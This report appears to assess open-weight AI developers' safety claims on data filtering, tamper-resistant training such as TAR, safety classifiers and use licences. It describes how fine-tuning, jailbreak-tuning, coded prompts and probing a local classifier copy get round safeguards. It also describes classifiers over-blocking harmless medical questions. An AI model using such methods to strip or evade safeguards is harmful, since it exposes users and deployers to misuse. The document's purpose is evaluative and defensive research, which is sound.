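A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding another defence after pretraining helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

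This is a serious weakness for a model that can search the web. The 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* argues that the model may add little, because a person could use the search tool directly. That is convincing when the answer is a sentence in a paper, but less so when a novice needs help understanding the paper or working out why an experiment failed.

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge by reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes research in which models inferred a hidden concept from training examples that each revealed only part of it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o worked out which invented chatbot had produced certain examples by using facts it had learned about the chatbots earlier in training. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

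In these puzzles, the training data contained all the necessary clues, but many facts in biology come from experiments, and a model cannot deduce them if nothing it has read points to them. The protein models partly support this, because learning about some virus families did little to help them with the families that the researchers had removed. But further training on permitted, non-viral data closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap on one task. None of these filtering studies tested a model with strong reasoning, so a developer that relies on filtering should run that test itself, with web access turned off to see what the model can work out alone.

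### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents. Tendencies such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, don't depend on particular facts. This could explain the mixed results of Safety Pretraining, a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that filtered toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. Maini and colleagues' explanation was that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones.

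Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. A developer could remove guides to breaking into networks, but removing everything that teaches a model how software works would ruin its ability to program. Roland and colleagues reduced what their models learned about cybersecurity, but they measured how well the models predicted the text of papers on the subject, not whether the models could carry out attacks. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities when they overlap.

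A pretraining filter can't control what a model learns in later training, which produced all of GLM-5.3's gains in hacking over GLM-5.2. A rater should therefore give a filtering claim far more weight for biology than for hacking.

### How to check a claim about secret data

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check a claim in a model card that dangerous material was filtered out by looking at the data. Other evidence can make the claim more credible.

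| Evidence | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published filter and error rates | Outsiders can judge what the filter would catch | Whether the developer applied it to all the data |
| Unfiltered comparison model | Separates the filter's effect from general weakness | Whether results from a small pair hold for a large model |
| Auditor access to the data | Confirms directly how much dangerous material remains | Whether the auditor saw everything used in training |
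| Hazard tests after fine-tuning | Outsiders can run them on downloaded weights | Why the model scored as it did |

A developer can publish a filter without publishing the dangerous material it removes. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but kept the removed documents private. A commercial developer could similarly describe the hazard in general terms, and report the share of documents removed and the filter's error rates.

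Comparing the model with one trained without the filter is the best way to find out what the filter achieved. Training a second trillion-parameter model would be extremely expensive, but a developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*. The developer should keep the unfiltered model private if it is capable enough to be dangerous.

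Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, shows why it matters to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that outside researchers found signs that harmful knowledge might persist in the model, and that common techniques could recover it. This is good evidence that filtering did not make the model safe. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out about a separate study of Evo 2, nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter.

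An auditor who checks only a random sample can miss thousands of dangerous documents. If an auditor reads 300,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing dangerous, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a training set of 410 million documents, roughly the size of the main one in *Deep Ignorance*, could still contain up to about 4,100 dangerous documents. The auditor should therefore also search the whole set with an independent classifier.

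Hazard tests on the released weights are most useful for disproving a filtering claim, since a high score after brief fine-tuning suggests that the model already had the knowledge. A low score is weaker evidence, even after long fine-tuning, because the model may simply be bad at science. Testers should use the base model, which has not had safety training, if the developer has published it.

### What developers have disclosed

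OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card states that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from, so it should not count as removal. OpenAI named the hazard and the origin of the filters, but neither account gives the share of documents removed or the error rates. The fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss can't show how well the filtering worked, since OpenAI published no results for an unfiltered version. The claim is at level 1 on the evidence scale.

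Some statements are even vaguer. The card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a closed model, mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", which almost any developer could claim.

Google and Meta also get a 1, for Gemma 3 and Llama 4. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists both among the companies that mentioned filtering harmful content, and finds that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Z.ai gets a 0 for GLM-4.5, because Casper and colleagues found no mention of filtering in its documentation. These grades apply only to those 2025 models, so a rater should check the documentation of each newer release.

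For this practice, the evidence levels are:

- **Level 0:** the developer does not mention removing dangerous material.
- **Level 1:** it says that it filtered the data, and perhaps names the subject.
- **Level 2:** it publishes a definition of the hazard, the general method, the share removed, error rates on real documents, and hazard scores before and after fine-tuning. For a highly capable model, it also compares filtered and unfiltered models, even if only small ones.
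- **Level 3:** outsiders have inspected the data, or have repeated the tests on filtered and unfiltered models.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are at level 2, and anyone with enough computing power could help raise them to level 3, because both the filtered and unfiltered weights are public. A commercial developer now at level 1 could improve most easily by publishing the share of documents removed and the filter's error rates, which it should already have if it chose its threshold carefully.

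## Claims that safeguards resist tampering

If a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer can also try to train it so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a claim of tamper resistance means little unless the developer states how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare claims of tamper resistance to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover better tools or longer attacks. A developer that calls its model "tamper-resistant" without specifying the tools or the time omits most of the information that such a rating provides.

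Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a more exact definition. The tester chooses a set of attacks and a level of harmful performance that counts as success, then counts the training steps each attack needs to reach that level:

resistance = the fewest steps any attack in the set needs to succeed

If three attacks need 4,000, 900 and 150 steps, the model's resistance is 150 steps. Testing more attacks can lower this number but never raise it, so a high number from a few attacks is weak evidence of resistance.

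### Tampering and hostile prompts

A model that resists hostile prompts well can still be vulnerable to tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested models whose training had made them good at refusing such prompts. After fine-tuning, roughly 73% to 85% of the hostile prompts worked.

A defence against fine-tuning can also fail without any change to the model's weights. Tamirisa and colleagues designed their defence, TAR, to withstand fine-tuning and did not train it against hostile prompts. When Qi and colleagues gave an early TAR model a multiple-choice biology test in the usual format, it scored about 25%, no better than guessing. It scored more than 45% when they put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers.

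A rater should therefore ask for both kinds of test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that a safeguard that resists only fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### How tamper-resistant training works

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a well-known early attempt at this kind of training. It simulates the attacker while the developer can still change the model:

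1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles how the model represents dangerous biology.
2. A simulated attacker briefly fine-tunes the model to undo the safeguard.
3. The developer measures how dangerous the attacked version has become.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks.
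5. The process repeats with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

In simplified notation, the training looks for weights θ that minimise:

a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × L(θ)

D is the danger that remains after an attack, and L is the loss of ordinary ability. The developer chooses a and b to set how much each one matters. The second term is needed because a model whose weights are random noise would resist tampering perfectly but be useless.

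The choice of D strongly affected the results. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model disrupted the start of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material gave better protection, which lasted throughout the simulated attack.

Researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on its biology safeguard. The attacked models averaged 35% on a hazardous biology test, compared with 61% to 66% for four other defences and 70.5% for the undefended model. The researchers described TAR as resisting attacks of up to 5,000 steps, though their attacks used 500 by default. The biology safeguard lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67% to 55%. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 64% of hostile prompts still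 worked, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### How small changes to a test made defences look durable

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, re-examined TAR and an older defence called RepNoise. They tested the models that the original researchers had released, using only the kinds of attack those researchers claimed the defences could withstand. Both defences proved much weaker than the first results suggested.

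One reason was that an attack's results can vary by chance from run to run, and an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. The original RepNoise tests fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs in some settings left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also ran three of the published TAR attacks five times each. The original results were within the range they found, but the most successful run of each attack raised the defended model's score on the biology test above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

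Using different training software or slightly different settings also made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. Fine-tuning the model on material that left out the dangerous subject brought back much of its biology knowledge, so the model still contained that knowledge. A rater should therefore be wary of the word "unlearned" in a model card.

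Averaging results can also hide a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average over all their attacks, but most of these were variations on one approach. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 27% on a hazard test and two others raise it to 65%. The average is just under 30%, which looks like a success, but anyone who uses either of the two stronger attacks will defeat the safeguard. A rater assessing deliberate misuse should therefore look for the worst result.

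Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. A later TAR model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

The researchers tested only two defences, TAR and RepNoise, both on small models, and they accept that such defences may still make attacks harder. Their results are strong evidence against the original claims about both defences, but they can't show that every later method will fail.

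### What TamperBench found

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models in a consistent way. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Two of the nine simulated a well-meaning user customising a model, and the rest simulated an attacker.

For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched for the most damaging settings, usually in 40 trials. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to an attacker. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

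At least one attack raised each model's score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, a type of adversarial fine-tuning, was the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Two other, more ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so the choice among the three made little difference. Manipulating the models' internal activity had a milder effect on the larger ones. Even customising the models for harmless purposes weakened their safeguards.

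The table compares two of the defended Llama models with the original.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst harmfulness after tampering | General ability before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, kept the model useful but barely reduced the worst result. TAR reduced it more but made the model much less useful. About 8 points of TAR's 27-point loss in usefulness came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This damage may also explain some of TAR's apparent safety, since a weaker model gives less convincing answers to harmful questions too.

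The researchers then applied seven defences to three models. Four barely changed average harmfulness on the two models that already had safety training. Two others severely damaged the Llama models without making them safe. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Another experiment shows why a claim has to specify the attacker. The researchers tuned two defences to withstand a deliberately weak attack. One of them, Booster, then reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, neither defence got harmfulness below 0.82 in any configuration. A developer could truthfully publish the 0.07 figure and still badly mislead readers.

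Hossain and colleagues ran smaller tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters and found them as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter versions. This suggests size alone offers no protection, but the largest open models are far bigger. The study measures only whether models answer harmful requests, so it can't show how dangerous the answers would be in practice.

The February 2026 abstract of *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) called a method named Triplet a leading defence. The version for an August conference drops that finding and concludes that current defences largely fail. A rater should check for newer tests before giving credit for a defence that did well in an older one.

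### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues noticed a similar gap across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both this study and TamperBench, so the two aren't fully independent. However, Qi and colleagues separately reached a similar conclusion. *A Few Steps Further*, a 2026 survey of fifteen defences, found that they shared a weakness because each relied on too limited a model of the attacker.

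Data filtering has seemed more durable. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance for up to 10,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues dispute how much of this comes from the missing data. They made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same but let it learn faster. After a short attack, the filtered model scored about 15 points below the unfiltered one on new hazard questions without the change, and 6 points below with it. Filtering therefore kept some advantage, and the attack was far shorter than 10,000 steps, but a rater should still treat the 10,000-step figure as specific to the attacks tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

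Steps are also a poor measure of effort. A step can use any number of examples, so 500 steps might cover 4,000 examples in one study and 32,000 in another. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes. As with undoing a data filter, computing may be less of an obstacle than data and skill. However, the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are reducing the need for expertise. A developer should therefore report the money, data, time and skill it assumed in its test, as well as the number of steps.

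### What a claim needs to earn credit

Outsiders can attack published weights themselves, so they can check a claim of tamper resistance much more easily than a claim about secret training data. Hossain and colleagues have published software that can run a chosen set of attacks on a downloaded model. *TamperTest*, another public tool, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score, so it can distinguish a safeguard that fails at once from one that fails near the end.

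A developer could run such tests before release, so an untested claim deserves almost no credit. The main practical difficulty is model size. Nine attacks with 40 trials each come to 360 trials, which few outsiders could afford to run on a model with a trillion parameters. A rater can accept fewer trials for a model that large if the developer explains how it chose them.

A good claim, with invented numbers, might read: "Testers with $5,000 each made 200 attempts using nine kinds of tampering. In the worst case, the model complied with 30% of harmful requests. The defence lowered the model's general ability score by two points." Another team could check a claim like this, and a reader could judge whether $5,000 is enough.

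The evidence levels for this practice are:

- **Level 0:** the developer says nothing about tamper resistance.
- **Level 1:** it says the safeguards resist tampering, but doesn't describe the attacker or publish results.
- **Level 2:** it publishes the attacker's resources, the general kinds of attack, the worst result over repeated runs and the loss of ordinary ability.
- **Level 3:** outsiders have attacked the released model with methods they chose themselves.

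One successful attack within the stated limits disproves a claim, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester was unlucky or unskilled. The choice of tests matters even for careful work. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a new defence against attacks that remove refusals by editing the weights, reports that earlier defences of this kind had each been tested against at most one such attack. Its researchers tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models, and repeated the runs to account for chance. That is a much better test, but the defence's designers ran it, so the result stays at level 2 until someone else repeats it.

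### Whether an honest failure deserves credit

Suppose a developer tries to make its safeguards tamper-resistant, finds that its own testers can remove them in an afternoon, and publishes the result. The developer should get credit for testing the safeguards and reporting the failure, but none for their strength, because the model is no safer than if the developer had never tried. Publishing the result lets businesses that download the model know not to rely on its refusals, and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. Withholding that credit would encourage developers to keep quiet about failures.

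Developers may make a token attempt, announce that it failed and collect the credit. A rater can guard against this by checking whether the attempt used a serious method and whether the release decision then assumed that the safeguards would fail. A developer that reports the failure but still cites its safeguards as a reason the release is safe should lose the credit.

| What the developer does | Credit for testing and reporting | Credit for strong safeguards |
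|---|---|---|
| Claims resistance without a test | None | None |
| Makes a serious attempt, reports that it failed and plans accordingly | Substantial | None |
| Reports success against a stated attacker | Substantial | Some, more if outsiders confirm it |
| Reports a good average but plays down an attack that worked | Partial | Based on the worst result |

The original TAR study belongs in the last row. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed that one kind of fine-tuning largely defeated their defence, which helped others assess it, but they did not emphasise this failure in their main claims.

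A developer can also deserve credit for the smaller claim that its safeguards survive ordinary customisation better than before. In the TamperBench results, CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless customisation from 0.35 to 0.26, even though it did almost nothing against attackers. Such a result would support this claim, and the improvement would help a business that fine-tunes a model without intending to make it dangerous.

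### Whether absence should cost points

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) repeatedly uses the remark "No tamper-resistant safeguards". If no method works reliably, deducting points for lacking one lowers every open-weight developer's grade without distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. It could also push developers to adopt defences that ruin a model's usefulness or make claims they haven't tested. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes several newer approaches as promising but not yet demonstrated on frontier models.

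A capable model is more dangerous without durable safeguards, whether or not anyone knows how to build them. This is the main argument for deducting points here, but a rater can account for the danger when judging the results of adversarial fine-tuning and the decision to publish the weights. Deducting points here as well would count the same problem twice.

A developer should lose points if its case for release depends on tamper resistance it hasn't demonstrated. Thinking Machines didn't rely on tamper resistance in its case for releasing Inkling. It stated that refusals were not a durable safeguard and tested variants that didn't refuse. Its assessment had other gaps, but a rater has no reason to mark it down for lacking tamper resistance.

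This rule should change if outsiders confirm that a defence withstands expensive attacks on a large model while reducing the model's abilities only a little, and if other developers can afford to use it. A developer that releases a highly capable model without that defence should then have to explain why.

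## Safety classifiers and other tools released with the weights

A developer that can't make safeguards last inside the weights can still publish separate tools for people to run around the model. The most common is a safety classifier, a second and usually smaller model that screens the inputs or outputs of the first. In a typical chatbot, it works like this:

1. A user sends a message.
2. The classifier labels the message safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category such as self-harm.
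3. If the message is safe, the main model writes an answer.
4. The classifier checks the answer before the user receives it.
5. If either check fails, the user gets whatever the chatbot's builder has chosen, such as a standard refusal or a transfer to a person.

Developers also publish other tools, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a tiny model that detects only attempts to trick the main model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes NeMo Guardrails, a code library for keeping a chatbot off chosen topics.

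All these tools protect honest deployers and their users, but they do nothing against someone who runs the weights without them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says such safeguards "can be trivially disabled" but are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies building products. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the same, citing the institute.

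### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta trained Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the rules means retraining it.

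OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, the deployer's written policy and the content to judge. It reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. A games forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, see which posts the tool misclassifies and reword the rule the same day.

This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which messages a similar reasoning tool reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches. The deployer also has to write a good policy, because gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a rival tool, had to supply its own policy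 to test gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under several policies at once, so these figures understate the tool's accuracy on a single policy. For example, a tool that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent (0.86⁵). OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so a deployer can't work out the tool's accuracy on a single policy.

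### How accurate the tools are

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 classifiers on English and Chinese material covering nine kinds of harm. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the tool flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows one tool from each of five major developers, in the largest version of that tool that they tested.

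| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 67% | 51% | 63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 87% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 86% | 78% | 81% |

More than half of the prompts were harmful, so a tool that flagged every prompt would have scored roughly 70%, better than Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of harm, which could explain some misses, but its main fault was blocking too much safe material. Llama Guard 4 and the OpenAI and NVIDIA tools instead missed too much harmful material. PolyGuard 8B, an academic tool with one of the best balances between these two errors on prompts, still missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

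The middle column covers the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal, so a deployer that displays it needs to screen it too. All five tools also scored below 50% on prompts that attackers had disguised with simple codes.

Three AI models supplied most of the labels in this test, and one was a Qwen model, which may have favoured Alibaba's classifier. Other tests give very different results. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also written at Alibaba, ShieldGemma 9B averages 86% across many languages. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 87% in its "loose" mode, which treats controversial material as safe, and 80% in its "strict" mode, which treats it as unsafe. But on a different multilingual test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), strict mode scores 13 to 44 points higher than loose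 mode in the languages listed. The two tests evidently differ in what they count as unsafe.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that ten classifiers did worse on newly written prompts than on public test prompts, which may have been in their training data. A rater should therefore give little weight to a single accuracy score and ask for separate rates of missed harm and false alarms on new prompts.

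### A hospital's chatbot

Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot for patients and staff on an open-weight model. It wants working safeguards, and nearly all its users mean no harm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, this gives slightly lower catch rates than the paper states.

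| Classifier | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (IBM) | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's hosted moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

A false-alarm rate of 7.4% is a serious problem when harmful queries are rare. If the chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day and ten are harmful, Llama Guard would block about ten harmful questions and 739 harmless ones. Staff would need answers to some of the harmless ones. In the study, Llama Guard blocked a question about which sedative infusion rates suppress breathing in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent this.

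How much Llama Guard helps the hospital depends on the hospital's main model. Llama 3.1 8B by itself gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the harmful queries, and adding Llama Guard cut this to 0.1%. But the score for safe, useful help fell from 96 to 1 out of 100, because Llama Guard blocked answers that steered people towards proper care. For a suicidal patient, a bare refusal could be worse than the model's own answer.

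The hospital could show these patients a crisis line instead, but only if the classifier identifies the right kind of harm. When Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on this, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 62% and NVIDIA's tool scored 27%.

The classifier is far more valuable if the main model has stopped refusing many harmful queries. UltraMedical, a version of the same Llama model with extra medical training, gave unsafe answers to 61% of the harmful queries. Llama Guard missed 1.4% of those queries, so putting it in front of UltraMedical would have cut unsafe answers to 1.4% at most. The best reason for developers to supply a separate classifier is that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals but leaves the classifier unchanged.

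### A hostile user with a private copy

Someone who downloads the same model to plan an attack can choose not to run the classifier. Llama Guard would then stop none of their queries, even though it would stop 98.6% of the tested queries at the hospital. A more accurate version would not change this, and neither would including the classifier in the developer's example code, because the user can leave that part out.

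If the same person used the hospital's chatbot, the classifier would screen their messages like anyone else's. These tools can therefore stop some malicious people, as long as those people rely on a service that someone else controls.

Publishing a classifier may slightly help attackers, who can practise on their own copy until they find wording that gets past it, then try that wording on the hospital's chatbot. The hospital should add its own checks, but this risk is a weak reason to withhold a tool that many honest deployers could use.

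### Whether anyone switches the tools on

No one appears to have published a count of the deployers or hosting services that run safety classifiers with open-weight models. Evidence from closed models gives little reason to assume that most do. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the major closed-model platforms leave many safeguards to their customers. For example, OpenAI offers a free moderation service and advises customers to build it into their own software, but does not enforce that advice.

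Many people run open models without any platform. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally, that outsiders could reach over the internet. Of these, 48% could use tools, for example to run code. SecurityWeek reports that at least 201, or about 0.1%, used instructions that explicitly removed safety guardrails, but the rest did not necessarily have a classifier. The exposed computers may also be unusual, because Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner changes a setting.

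Some developers don't want safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend models without them, and classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. A better classifier is unlikely to change what these developers do.

OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around the model. The document therefore can't show which safeguards users will have. A rater can credit a developer for supplying a good tool but should not assume that anyone uses it. A developer that wants credit for adoption could name the hosting services that run its classifier by default.

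### What deserves credit

A classifier deserves more credit if the developer has tested it on the released model's own answers and reasoning. A classifier can perform poorly on a model even when both come from the same developer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is built on the older Gemma 2, scored 62% on answers from Qwen3 models but only 51% on answers from Google's own Gemma 4 models. Timing also matters. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard almost three months after gpt-oss, too late for the first people who built products on the model.

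The classifier should also be on by default in the developer's reference code, the example software that shows people how to run the model. Deployers then have to choose to leave it out, and a rater can check the default by running the code. A classifier need not take much compute to run. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and scored only three points below the 8-billion-parameter version on prompts. A tool that classifies content by reading a written policy also needs a usable default policy, which gpt-oss-safeguard lacks.

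Developers should publish results for each language they claim to support. OpenRouter's *NVIDIA* page lists 12 languages for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, but the list doesn't show how well the model works in each one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but the test measured how well the model answered exam questions, not how well it classified content.

Finally, someone has to maintain the tool as models and attacks change. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 in June 2026, less than three months after the version described in *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*. Frequent updates are a good sign, but a rater should check whether they fix known weaknesses, such as the poor results on coded prompts.

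On the evidence scale, a developer's unsupported claim that its classifier is accurate is at level 1. Publishing the test method, missed-harm rates and false-alarm rates raises the claim to level 2, and independent tests raise it to level 3. Llama Guard 4 has level 3 evidence, but the results are poor, so it should get a low score for accuracy.

### Why good tools should not offset missing tests

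Developers should get credit for these tools under accidental harm and ordinary misuse. The tools can stop a chatbot from giving a patient dangerous advice, or stop a customer from using a company's assistant to write threats. They offer less protection against severe misuse, such as building a biological weapon, because anyone serious about it has a strong reason to run a private copy of the model without them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore concludes that developers must concentrate on measures that take effect before release or keep working afterwards.

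Averaging a developer's scores for tools and for testing after adversarial fine-tuning could hide a serious gap. A developer that scores 9 out of 10 for tools and 1 for testing has the same average as one that scores 5 for both, but it knows almost nothing about what its model could do if malicious users modified it. A rater should report the two scores separately and never let a high score for tools make up for a low score for testing.

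The main objection is that a classifier on a popular hosted service might stop some people who want to cause severe harm, or alert the operator, because they are unskilled and will use whichever chatbot is easiest to find. Hosting services therefore have a good reason to run one, and a rater could credit those that do. But this does little to justify raising the developer's score for severe misuse, because the developer can't make a host run the classifier, and the same unskilled person may be able to download a version of the model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals.

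## Acceptable-use licences and whether they can be enforced

An acceptable-use licence lets people use a model on condition that they avoid listed uses, such as fraud or building weapons. It doesn't change what the model can do, so it prevents harm only if people choose to obey it or someone makes them.

### What the licences say

Software developers used the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences long before AI companies did. Both are permissive, so people can use, change and sell the work for almost any purpose. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, add a list of banned uses. BLOOM was released under one, and OpenRAIL-M is a more general version. Some companies write their own terms instead. Meta's Llama Community License bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

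| Licence | Banned uses | What must accompany copies and derivatives | How permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | The copyright and licence notice | No termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files | Copyright permission is irrevocable; patent permission ends if the user sues over patents in the work |
| OpenRAIL-M | A list attached to the licence | The same use restrictions, as an enforceable term | The licensor reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence |
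| Llama Community License | Meta's acceptable-use policy | A copy of the licence | Meta can terminate it for a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

A ban on harmful uses achieves little if someone can fine-tune the model and publish the result without the ban. OpenRAIL-M addresses this most directly by requiring anyone who shares a derivative to bind the next user to the same restrictions. Its definition of a derivative includes a model trained to imitate the original's outputs.

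Some developers use a permissive licence and publish a list of banned uses separately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rarely works. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms, and its conditions for sharing the work don't restrict how people use it. A separate policy therefore conflicts with the licence, and the licence often prevails. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy on its website, but most of its Qwen models use Apache 2.0 and their model cards don't mention the policy.

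Chae and colleagues propose adapting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a use policy. This would remove the conflict, but the resulting licence would not count as open source because it restricts use.

### Which models carry restrictions

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in their model card or licence. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence. The other 17 were Gemma models, which had a separate policy from Google. Permissive licences covered 307 of the 500, including 96 Qwen models.

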